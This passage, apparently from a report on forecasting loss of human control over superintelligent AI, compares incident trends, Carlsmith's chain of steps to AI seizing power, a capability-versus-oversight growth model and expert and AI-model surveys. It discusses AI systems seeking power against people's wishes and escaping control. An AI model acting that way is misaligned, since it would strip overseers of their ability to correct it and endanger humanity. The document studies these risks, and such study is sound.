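Some forecasters extrapolate the number of recorded incidents. One model, fitted to the public AI Incident Database, projects that the annual count will grow 6- to 11-fold by 2030, or 43% to 62% a year over five years. It assumes exponential growth and allows for a faster rate from 2021. In tests on 2022 to 2024, it didn't always beat a simple average of recent years, but it did much better than that average in 2024, when the count surged.

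The model predicts the number of incidents multiplied by the share that people report. One person compiled about half the reports in the database, so that person's habits could shape the trend. Developers' own disclosures have the same weakness. California alleges that OpenAI had published 27 loss-of-control incidents when it had told investigators of more than 80. No court has tested those figures, but they would mean that the public knew of about a third of the incidents. If OpenAI had 80 incidents in each of two years but published 34% of them in the first and 90% in the second, the published count would rise from 27 to 72 with no change in how its agents behaved.

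Reports also arrive late. Financiarul found 19 incidents on OpenAI's disclosure page, most of them from May or June, which the company discovered or published only months later. The latest months in such a series will therefore look safer than they were. A forecaster can correct for this if she knows the usual delay. If developers have typically reported only 40% of a quarter's incidents by the time it ends, and they have reported 20, the likely total is 50.

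The definition of an incident can change the count by far more than either bias. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that leading AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents that September, several hundred times the number in California's complaint. The broader count presumably includes many trivial events. A forecaster should fix a definition and a severity level before drawing a trend, and should prefer rates per million agent tasks to totals. Even then, the database covers mostly misuse, misinformation and system failures, so growth in its total is a poor guide to whether people could stop a superintelligence.

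### Starting from theory

Some researchers start from arguments about the technology rather than from past cases. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), treats loss of control as the "default outcome" of superintelligence in the near term. The team argues that developers barely understand how their systems work and have no robust way to steer them, so a superintelligence would probably pursue goals that people didn't intend, and people couldn't stop it. On this view, the absence of past disasters isn't reassuring, because no past system was capable enough to cause one.

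The word "default" makes this a conditional forecast. The team rates the risk of losing control as high if companies continue with little regulation or if the US government races to build superintelligence, and as low if countries agree to halt dangerous development. To give one overall probability, the team would therefore also have to forecast whether governments will act.

To turn the theory into a starting probability, a forecaster has to estimate how likely it is to be right. If she gives it a 50% chance, and puts the chance of losing control at 90% if the theory is right and 5% if it is wrong, her starting probability is 47.5%. If she gives the theory only a 10% chance, her starting probability is 13.5%. Forecasters disagree mostly about how likely the theory is to be right. Lohn notes that the more worried forecasters put more weight on multi-step theoretical arguments, while sceptics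 doubted that such arguments are useful. The theory could gain support if its predictions about nearer events came true. The incidents of 2026 fit it fairly well, but they also fit the critics' view that companies were careless.

### Whether any number is justified

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, reject all these ways of setting a probability for use in public policy. They argue that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic with past frequencies, a theory or her own track record, and that none of these works for extinction by AI. They reissued the essay in 2026 and consider current estimates no more rigorous than those of 2024.

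They place forecasts on a spectrum according to how well past frequencies can guide them. A coin toss has a nearly perfect reference class. Insurers' estimates of accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data used, and geopolitical forecasts might vary more. They place extinction by AI much further along the spectrum, and they think we can learn nothing about losing control of a superintelligence from animal extinctions, the industrial revolution or mass-casualty accidents.

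Forecasters can sometimes use theory instead of past frequencies to estimate a probability. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts, and physicists can calculate how large an impact would ruin agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor think this works only because the system is purely physical. With AI, the unknowns concern technology and government, and no one has a comparable model of either.

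That leaves personal judgement, which can differ widely between groups. In one forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the probability of extinction by AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think track records can show whom to trust. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, they calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to identify the better forecaster with confidence from their Brier scores.

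The figure of a trillion questions assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects their scores far more than the difference between them does. If they answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and a similar calculation gives about 80,000. If every question is about an event with a true chance below 1%, roughly 800 are enough. A forecaster's habit of overestimating small risks can therefore be detected, at least on rare events that resolve quickly. The objection about reference classes still holds, because someone who forecasts rare bank failures very well may know nothing about superintelligence.

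Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect inflated estimates. People who find AI frightening are more likely to study its risks. Some scoring rules impose an infinite penalty on forecasters who call an event impossible when it later happens, which encourages anyone with a wide range to report the upper end. They leave aside the reasons for underestimates, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom.

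The strongest reply is that decisions imply a probability anyway. Suppose a government rejects a precaution that costs $100 billion and would halve the chance of a $100 trillion loss. On a simple comparison of costs and benefits, that makes sense only if the chance of the loss is below 100 / (0.5 × 100,000), or 0.2%. Officials who refuse to state a number still act as though the chance were below 0.2%, but nobody can examine their reasons. One reader of the essay made a similar point, that if the risk is so uncertain, it is hard to see what justifies the essay's confidence that restricting AI is unnecessary and would probably increase the danger.

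Officials can't avoid the question, but that doesn't make their answers reliable. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out that a personal probability only has to be consistent with the holder's other beliefs, so a coherent forecaster can still be badly wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept in principle that people can give probabilities to unique events, but they object that a government owes the public an explanation for burdensome rules, and a hunch doesn't provide one. *How do we make uncertainty usable* disagrees strongly with this objection but suggests getting around it by looking for numbers that would be acceptable under the ordinary procedures for handling risk.

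Another reader of the essay argued that both sides lack a natural baseline for the probability of losing control of AI. For an asteroid strike, the baseline is the chance of impact if nobody tries to prevent it. AI has no equivalent, because companies make their systems controllable as part of making them useful. A starting probability for losing control therefore means little unless the forecaster states what precautions she assumes.

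### Deciding across a range

Lohn proposes replacing the single probability with two numbers, belief and plausibility. Belief is the strength of the evidence that an event will happen, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence that it won't. In his example, you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Your belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because you know of one star. The plausibility is 4/6, because the three hidden sides could also have stars. Someone forced to give a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three sides she has seen has a star.

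The gap between belief and plausibility measures ignorance, which a single probability does not show. An expert who gives catastrophe a 25% chance might have strong evidence on both sides, with belief and plausibility both at 25%. Or she might have almost no evidence, with a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7%. Lohn admits that the numbers remain guesses and that the rules for combining experts can give strange results. If two independent experts assign 15% and 20% to catastrophe and leave the rest unassigned, their combined belief in catastrophe is 32%. If they instead assign the rest to safety, it is 3% or 4%, depending on the rule.

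Governments can also look for policies that make sense across a wide range of probabilities. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible. They favour reducing uncertainty and building resilience over drastic measures, which they expect to do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology. MIRI's team wants to halt AI development, but it also argues that having the technical and legal means to do so would be worthwhile even for people who doubt the danger.

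A hypothetical example shows how much this approach can settle. In it, losing control costs 1,000 units. Building the means to halt costs 0.5 units and cuts the risk by a third, because they might be used in time. Halting now costs 50 units and cuts the risk by 90%. The table gives the expected total cost of each policy.

| Policy | If the risk is 0.1% | If it is 10% | If it is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
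| Do nothing | 1.0 | 100 | 500 |
| Build the means to halt | 1.2 | 67 | 334 |
| Halt now | 50 | 60 | 100 |

Building the means to halt beats doing nothing at any risk above 0.15%, so people who disagree about almost everything else could support it. Whether to halt now is harder to settle. One common rule is to choose the policy that can never turn out much worse than the best one available. If the risk lies between 0.1% and 10%, building the means to halt is at most 7 units worse than the best policy, while the other two can be 40 or more units worse. If the range extends to 50%, building the means to halt can be 234 units worse, and halting now becomes the safer choice because it is at most 49 units worse. A government that uses a range instead of a single number still has to justify the top of the range, and Narayanan and Kapoor would put it far lower than MIRI's team would.

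## Combining the parts into one probability

After choosing a starting probability, a forecaster has to combine it with her views on when superintelligence will arrive, how hard it will be to control and how developers will behave. She can list the steps that lead to disaster and multiply their probabilities, or she can estimate whether a control method will be ready before the system that needs it.

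### A chain of steps

The best-known chain is by Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) estimates the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. The estimate concerns systems that outperform the best humans at work that brings power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. These systems also make plans and understand what they could gain from power over people.

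The table gives Carlsmith's probability for each step, assuming the earlier steps have happened. It also gives the range of the reviewers' answers in his *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), leaving out the two highest and two lowest for each step. The last column shows how the final probability changes if one step's probability varies across that range and the others stay at Carlsmith's values.

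| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Reviewers | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 30–85% | 2.4–6.7% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 50–80% | 3.2–5.1% |
| Systems that won't seek power against people's wishes are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 30–75% | 3.9–9.6% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 40–90% | 3.2–7.1% |
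| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power as a result | 40% | 20–80% | 2.6–10.3% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 70–98% | 3.8–5.3% |

Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to 5.1%, and he would add a percentage point or two for routes to disaster that don't fit the steps. He didn't think the result was precise. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood, and low values for the steps gave 1% while high values gave 40%.

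In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. Even if he had become certain of the first step, the product would have risen only to 7.9%, so he had probably become more pessimistic about later steps too. But the changes may have been small, because raising each of the first five numbers by 15% of its value doubles the product.

The 5.1% accounts for the chance that nobody builds such systems. A forecaster who wants to know whether people could control them should start from the third step, which gives 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 10%.

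The reviewers' overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest, assigning 0.1% to the third step and 0.5% to the fifth. He wanted a stronger argument that AI systems would seek power at all, and he doubted that people would lose power permanently.

### Whether long chains bias the answer

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky argues that people who split an event into many steps tend to underestimate its probability. They don't raise the probabilities of later steps enough to account for the earlier steps having happened, and they overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so every extra step lowers the product. Someone who never gives a step more than 80% can't give a ten-step event more than 11%.

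His example is an article from August 2015 in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to become the Republican nominee. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage and multiplied these to get about 2%. Once Trump had passed four stages, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put Trump's chance at 74%. Trump's early wins were evidence that he was a stronger candidate than Silver had thought.

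The steps to an AI disaster could share a cause in the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that developers and governments are careless, and that each of six steps has a 90% chance of happening if they are and a 40% chance if they aren't. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6%. The correct answer is 0.2 × 0.9<sup>6</sup> + 0.8 × 0.4<sup>6</sup>, or 11%. If the first five steps happen, the chance that developers and governments are careless rises to 94%, and the chance of the sixth step rises to 87%.

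Everyone agrees that multiplying the right conditional probabilities gives the right answer, but there is disagreement about whether people can estimate them. Kaufman, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replies that two bad examples don't show that the method usually fails, and that businesses use it fairly successfully to predict how many people will complete each stage on the way to a purchase. However, a business can check its estimates against thousands of customers, and nobody can do that for Carlsmith's steps.

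Soares raises Yudkowsky's objection directly with Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Carlsmith answers that some claims do require many things to happen, such as the claim that you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, just after you win the lottery. He thinks the forecaster should find the shared causes and make each one its own step. In the example above, she would first estimate the chance of carelessness, then work out a separate chain for each case.

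The number of steps explains little of the disagreement between Carlsmith and Soares. Carlsmith also wrote a three-step version of his argument, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. Soares gave the same three steps 85%, 95% and 95%, and got 77%. Carlsmith's three-step result is close to his six-step one, but he already knew the six-step answer, so the agreement is weak evidence that the longer chain was unbiased.

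The answers of 21 superforecasters who later reviewed the report are better evidence of a problem. Their final median answers to the six steps multiply to 0.2%, but their median answer to the whole question was 1%. Part of the gap arises because a product of medians needn't equal the median of the products. But that can't explain why one forecaster gave 15% overall when their own six numbers multiply to 0.4%. A forecaster should therefore estimate the overall probability directly as well as step by step, and look for the reason if the two results differ.

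A forecaster can also write out the steps for the opposite conclusion. Carlsmith did this by listing six ways to avoid catastrophe, but each probability was 100% minus the original one, so the two versions were bound to agree. Soares instead recommends listing steps that must all succeed for humanity to survive. For example, somebody has to find a method of control, it has to be ready in time, every developer of a superintelligence has to use it, and it has to keep working.

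Suppose a cautious forecaster gives each of these four steps 70%. Her chance of keeping control is then 24%. If she also gives 70% to each step of a four-step chain to disaster, her chance of losing control is 24% as well. The two chances should add up to 100% but add up to only 48%, so at least one chain is badly wrong. Carlsmith's numbers imply a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe if people can build such systems and want to. To match that, the four steps to survival would have to average more than 97%.

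Carlsmith objects to this check because survival may not require every step. Alignment could turn out to be easy enough for a fairly incompetent research community to solve. The objection is fair, but a forecaster can account for it by estimating how likely people are to survive when one of the steps fails.

### A race between two dates

The organisers of the 2022 London meeting calculated the odds that alignment would be solved before AGI arrived. For illustration only, they assumed a normal distribution for the date of a solution, with a mean of 2037 and a standard deviation of 10 years. They drew random dates from this distribution and from Metaculus's AGI forecast, and the solution came first in 58.7% of the draws.

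The published forecasts provide a check on this figure. According to Epoch AI's comparison of AGI forecasts, Metaculus gave a 10% chance of AGI by 2025, 29% by 2030, 50% by 2039, 63% by 2050 and 83% by 2100. The table assumes that the probability is spread evenly within each period.

| AGI arrives | Probability | Average chance that a solution already exists | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2025 | 10% | 9% | 0.9 points |
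| 2025–2030 | 19% | 17% | 3.3 points |
| 2030–2039 | 21% | 40% | 8.5 points |
| 2039–2050 | 13% | 76% | 9.9 points |
| After 2050, or never | 37% | over 99% | 36.8 points |
| Total | 100% | | 59.4% |

So the figure does follow from the AGI forecast of the time. (The organisers' formula names "weak" AGI as its input, but that seems to be a slip. Forecasters then expected weak AGI around 2028, and with half the probability before that date, the answer could hardly reach 58.7%.)

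More than half of the 58.7% comes from futures in which AGI arrives after 2050 or never. If AGI arrives by 2050, the solution has only a 36% chance of coming first under the same numbers. The 58.7% therefore depended mostly on the chance that AGI would take a long time. *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) reports that by March 2023 the expected date of AGI had moved to only about ten years away.

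If both dates have normal distributions, a formula can replace the random draws:

chance that the solution comes first = Φ((μ<sub>A</sub> − μ<sub>S</sub>) / √(σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>S</sub>² − 2ρσ<sub>A</sub>σ<sub>S</sub>))

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each date, A stands for AGI and S for the solution, ρ is the correlation between the dates, and Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. The illustrative values for AGI are a mean of 2033 and a standard deviation of 6 years, and those for the solution remain 2037 and 10 years. With no correlation, the chance that the solution arrives before AGI is Φ(−4/11.7), or 37%. Each year that AGI is delayed adds about three percentage points.

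A normal distribution leaves out the long tail of late dates. In October 2025, Metaculus's median date for the first AGI was June 2033, with quartiles of October 2028 and June 2045, so the forecast stretched much further after the median than before it. Using those quartiles instead of the normal curve raises the chance that the solution comes first to between 46% and 51%, depending on how far the tail extends. But the solution's distribution includes about a 15% chance that the solution existed by November 2026. If the forecaster rules out both a solution and AGI by then, the 37% falls to about 31%.

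She should also expect the two dates to move together. AI agents already do some alignment research, so faster AI progress would bring both dates forward, and a shortage of computing power would delay both. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance that the solution comes first falls from 37% to 32%, because the solution is expected later than AGI and the gap between the dates now varies less. If the solution were expected in 2030, three years before AGI, the same correlation would raise the chance from 60% to 63%. The correlation could also be negative, for example if governments held back AI development while safety research continued.

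### When AI does both kinds of research

A single correlation can't show how the gap between capability and oversight changes as AI takes over the research. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, give each its own equation:

growth of capability = c × A<sup>1−β</sup> × ((1 − θ)kA)<sup>λ</sup>

growth of oversight = c<sub>S</sub> × S<sup>1−β<sub>S</sub></sup> × (θkA)<sup>λ<sub>S</sub></sup>

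A is the capability of AI software and S is people's ability to align, monitor and control it. AI does all the research, so the workforce, kA, grows in proportion to capability. A share θ of the workforce works on oversight and the rest works on capability. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The constants c and c<sub>S</sub> set the speed of progress.

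If λ is greater than β and the share θ stays fixed, capability becomes infinite at a finite date. No real system could do this, and the working paper that the capability equation comes from treats that date as the point where the model breaks down. The equations also leave out limits on computing power and data. Li and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 for illustration, but they cite an estimate whose 90% interval for λ/β runs from 0.73 to 2.09. That interval includes values below 1, so there might be no explosion.

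If oversight gets a fixed share of the workforce, the long-run result depends on whether λ<sub>S</sub> − β<sub>S</sub> is smaller than λ − β. If it is, S/A falls towards zero whether that share is 5% or 95%. A larger share still changes the timing of the decline and the time available to intervene. The share determines the ratio's long-run value only if the two differences are exactly equal.

Slowing capability down does not always solve this. Li and colleagues give an example with λ = 2, β = 1, λ<sub>S</sub> = 1 and β<sub>S</sub> = 2, in which developers move more and more of the workforce to oversight as capability grows. Capability then grows only exponentially, whereas it would become infinite at time 1 if everyone kept working on it. The values below assume that oversight also starts at 1.

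| Time | Capability | Share of workforce on oversight | Oversight | Oversight / capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 63% | 2.6 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 148 | 92% | 16 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 99.3% | 208 | 0.009 |

Oversight ends up with nearly the whole workforce but still falls behind, because its ideas get harder to find so quickly. If β<sub>S</sub> were 1 instead of 2, the ratio would fall to about a half and then climb back towards 1. Li and colleagues chose these values to make a mathematical point, and they recommend measuring the exponents as well as the budget. Nobody has measured the exponents for oversight research.

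Li and colleagues also warn that their model assumes the ratio S/A can be used to judge whether oversight is adequate, and that this is "not a theorem about alignment". A low ratio might be enough if checking work is much easier than doing it, and a ratio of 1 might be too low if a single failure is fatal. A forecaster would need something like the oversight success curves to convert the ratio into a probability of control. Li and colleagues add that their results don't show that a fixed safety budget is useless, or that moving researchers to oversight is enough to make AI safe.

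### Which input matters most

A solution that comes first might not work, and people might keep control without one, perhaps because alignment proves easy or governments stop development in time. So the forecaster needs two more numbers:

chance of keeping control = r × s + (1 − r) × u

Here r is the chance that a solution comes first, s is the chance of keeping control if it does, and u is the chance of keeping control if it doesn't. The London organisers used 90% for the chance that a solution leads to human flourishing, a quantity similar to s. If s is 90%, r is 37% and u is 40% (an invented figure), the chance of keeping control is 58%.

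The forecaster has to make sure that u is conditional on having no solution in time. The organisers reduced researchers' average risk estimate, 28.7%, to allow for a possible solution, but noted that many such estimates already take safety research into account. Reducing those estimates again counts the effect of that research twice.

The table changes one input at a time. Except where stated, the dates are normal and uncorrelated.

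| Input | Starting value | Values tried | Solution comes first | People keep control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of control without a solution in time (u) | 40% | 10% to 80% | 37% | 39% to 84% |
| Mean date of the solution | 2037 | 2050 to 2030 | 7% to 60% | 44% to 70% |
| Mean date of AGI | 2033 | 2029 to 2040 | 25% to 60% | 52% to 70% |
| Chance of control with a solution in time (s) | 90% | 70% to 98% | 37% | 51% to 61% |
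| Shape of the AGI forecast | Normal | Metaculus's long tail | About 50% | About 65% |
| Standard deviation of the solution date | 10 years | 5 to 20 years | 30% to 42% | 55% to 61% |
| Correlation between the dates | 0 | 0.8 to −0.5 | 26% to 39% | 53% to 59% |
| Deadline | AGI | Superintelligence, 2.7 years later | 46% | 63% |

The order depends partly on the ranges, but the range for u isn't too wide. Soares's three-step numbers imply about a 10% chance of avoiding catastrophe once such systems are possible, while Carlsmith's imply more than 90%. Both figures include futures in which a solution comes first, so the chance without one should be somewhat lower.

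How much the dates matter also depends on u. If u were 90%, the same as s, the chance of control would be the same whether or not the solution arrived before AGI. If u were 10%, moving the solution's mean date from 2030 to 2050 would cut that chance from 58% to 16%. A forecaster who has spent most of her time on AGI dates should therefore work on u next, perhaps with a chain like Carlsmith's that assumes no solution arrives in time.

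## Asking experts, forecasters and AI models, and judging their answers

A forecaster without a good estimate for one of these inputs can borrow someone else's. Harford (2026) reports in *The problem with P(doom)* that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton considers a 10% chance of doom "not unreasonable" but adds that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. His figure is hard to use without a definition of doom or a deadline. Surveys at least specify the question and record who answered it.

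### The main surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly polls AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the panel's ninth wave, from May and June 2026, in which members estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave 2% by 2050, or 1% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the scenario closest to superintelligence, where AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median was 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100.

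AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the group emailed 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake. The researchers answered in December 2024, but AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026. Their mean estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power was 18.3%, and the median was 10%.

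A third source of forecasts is AI models alone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard called the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). It reports the median forecast of the four top eligible models on Epoch AI's capabilities index, with only one allowed per model family. At the launch in September these were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, all built by OpenAI or Anthropic. Their median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 6%, with individual forecasts ranging from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (Astra). By October, Harford found the dashboard's figure was below 5%.

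The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, mentioned earlier, provides an older comparison. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts. Hadshar and the institute that ran the tournament report its results for AI.

| Who answered | Outcome | By 2050 | By 2100 | No deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people | 0.73% | 2.13% | |
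| AI experts, 2022 | The same | 5% | 12% | |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | The same | 2% | 5% | |
| AIRO's four models, 2026 | AI catastrophe kills at least 10% of people | 6% | 12.3% | |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or lasting disempowerment | | | 10% (mean 18.3%) |

All the figures are medians unless marked.

### Why the answers differ

The researchers surveyed by AI Impacts seem about twice as worried as LEAP's experts, with a median of 10% against LEAP's median of 5% by 2100. The gap appears ninefold when AI Impacts' mean of 18.3% is compared with LEAP's median of 2% by 2050. AI Impacts set no deadline, so LEAP's figure for 2100 is the closer match. The remaining factor of two could come from the missing deadline, the different people, the eighteen months between the surveys or the different outcome, and the published figures aren't enough to tell how much each contributes.

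A forecast about control depends heavily on which outcome the question asks about. If a superintelligence took power and left everyone alive, that would count under AI Impacts' question but not under LEAP's. If terrorists used an obedient AI system to kill a billion people, the deaths could count under LEAP's question even though nobody had lost control of the system. Neither number can be used directly as the chance of losing control in the last section's formulas.

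The deadline also affects AIRO's forecasts more than LEAP's. AIRO's models give an AI catastrophe a 0.01% chance in the next twelve months and 0.47% by the end of 2030, which implies that the yearly risk is about 14 times higher after the first year. The yearly risk then doubles to about 0.28% for 2031 to 2050, and halves after that. The LEAP experts' medians imply a nearly constant risk of 0.06% to 0.09% a year. If compared only at 2030, the two forecasts are fairly close, at 0.47% for AIRO and 0.3% for LEAP.

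Small changes in a question's wording can affect forecasts as much as changes in its substance. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when every occupation could be automated. The first group gave an even chance by 2042 and the second by 2098, even though machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job. AI Impacts says in its *FAQ* that it keeps several wordings of the same question for this reason, and keeps each almost identical from year to year to measure change.

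Even when a question's wording stays the same, the median can exaggerate a change in opinion. The researchers' median probability of extinction or disempowerment doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from one round number to the next when few people have changed their minds. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question in 2024, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. If 2% of respondents had switched to an answer below 10%, the median would have fallen below 10%.

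The two groups of experts in the table probably differ because they were chosen differently. They forecast the same outcome, but the 2022 experts gave it more than twice the probability that LEAP's experts gave it in 2026, after four years of very fast progress in AI. Only 30 AI experts answered in 2022, and they were recruited for a tournament about existential risk, while LEAP draws on a wider range of professions.

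AI Impacts has a larger sample, but only about a tenth of those invited replied. If the rest would have averaged, for example, 5%, the mean for everyone invited would be about 6%, not 18.3%. The reported mean could also be too low. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of methods, warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. AI Impacts also thinks it reached too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

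Estimates are much higher when the threshold for a catastrophe is lower. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts answered questions about 24 kinds of risk over three rounds. A million deaths or $100 billion in losses was enough to count as catastrophic. For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts gave more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if current trends continue. The researchers warn against combining the risks because the categories overlap, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup>, or 85%, but if they were different descriptions of the same few events, it could be little more than 10%.

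LEAP provides a rough check. Its median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Multiplying these gives about 16% by 2031, although LEAP's threshold is easier to reach. So either the 18 risks overlap a lot or the two groups of experts disagree. Going through a long list of dangers one at a time may also make each seem more likely.

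An AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch gave a 59% chance that misaligned AI would do measurable damage to society by 2046, but the question defined misalignment broadly enough to include deliberate misuse and the erosion of democracy.

### A share mistaken for a probability

LEAP's conditional forecasts allow another check. If progress could only be slow or rapid, with risks of 1% and 5% respectively by 2050, an overall forecast of 2% would imply a 25% chance of rapid progress. However, medians don't have to combine this way, and progress could also be moderate. The institute's first report on LEAP, in November 2025, seemed to contain a matching number, a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030.

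But the panel had predicted what share of its own members would choose "rapid" at the end of 2030 as the best description of AI progress, not the probability that progress would be rapid. The average expert predicted 23%. Readers pointed out the mistake, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected both the report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

A forecaster could give that answer while being certain that progress won't be rapid, if she expects nearly a quarter of her colleagues to read the descriptions generously. Another might think rapid progress has a 40% chance and that everyone will recognise it if it happens. She should answer 40% if she reports the average share she expects, but 0% if she reports the most likely share. The question is still useful because the institute can settle it by polling the panel in 2030, but the answers don't give the probability of rapid progress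 needed to weight LEAP's two conditional forecasts.

### Rewarding people for predicting each other

The tournament's organisers used reciprocal scoring for questions with deadlines after 2030, because nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward the person who made it. Each participant gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Participants scored well if those predictions were close to the groups' actual answers.

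If the superforecasters' median for some catastrophe is 0.4%, a participant who predicted a median of 0.5% scores better than one who predicted 3%, whatever the true risk is. The method relies on the hope that a skilled group's answer follows the evidence, so that studying the evidence carefully is the best way to predict the answer. Hadshar reports some evidence that people who score well on this also forecast near-term events well, but nobody knows whether the same is true for distant events.

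The method's weakness is that it rewards participants for knowing what the group believes, including its mistakes. If the whole group underestimates a risk tenfold, a participant who shares the mistake gets full marks, while one who sees the true risk and assumes other skilled people will see it too gets a poor score. Something like this may have affected the tournament. Superforecasters outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups were equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another.

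The best reciprocal scorers estimated much lower risks. For extinction by AI by 2100, the median was 0.24% among the top fifth of the AI experts, against 3% among all the AI experts, and 0.088% among the top fifth of the superforecasters, against 0.38% among all the superforecasters. If reciprocal scores measure general skill, these results are reasons to lower one's forecast. However, the top fifth of the experts was only five people, so its median is one person's answer.

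### How slowly small probabilities are tested

Ordinary scoring also works on rare events, but it needs many questions. Suppose two forecasters answer 100 independent questions about unlikely events, and none of the events happens. One forecaster gave every event a 0.4% chance, roughly the superforecasters' figure for extinction, and the other gave every event 3%, roughly the experts' figure.

chance of that record if 0.4% is right: 0.996<sup>100</sup> = 67%

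chance of that record if 3% is right: 0.97<sup>100</sup> = 5%

If none of the 100 events happens, that record is 14 times as likely under the 0.4% forecast as under the 3% forecast. Someone who began undecided between the two should now be about 93% confident in the 0.4% forecast. But a single event would cut the factor to less than 2, and two events would favour the 3% forecast by about four to one. If the questions share causes, as questions about AI usually do, a hundred of them may provide only as much evidence as ten or twenty independent ones.

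Extinction itself is only one question. Spread over the years to 2100, risks of 0.38% and 3% are about 0.005% and 0.04% a year. Surviving ten more years would be 99.95% likely under the first forecast and 99.6% likely under the second, so it would be almost no evidence of which is right.

Harford sees an advantage in AIRO's forecasts of smaller losses, because people can observe such losses and may learn something about larger ones. How much they learn depends on how the two are related. LEAP's median expert expects about one event by 2050 with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and gives a 2% chance to one that kills over 10% of humanity, or more than 800 million people. If every tenfold increase in deaths made an event ten times rarer, the forecast for the smaller event would imply a chance of about 1 in 16 million for the larger one. To reach 2%, a tenfold increase would have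 to make events only 1.7 times rarer. These figures are rough because some events would qualify through financial damage alone. The experts must therefore expect the worst catastrophes to be different from scaled-up accidents, perhaps involving AI systems that nobody can stop. Counting accidents is a good way to test the 62% forecast, but not the assumption that the worst catastrophes would be different.

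### Forecasters' record on AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the 38 tournament questions, out of 172, that have resolved so far. Four of them were about how well AI systems would do on tests of ability, and both groups underestimated the systems on all four. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result.

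| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

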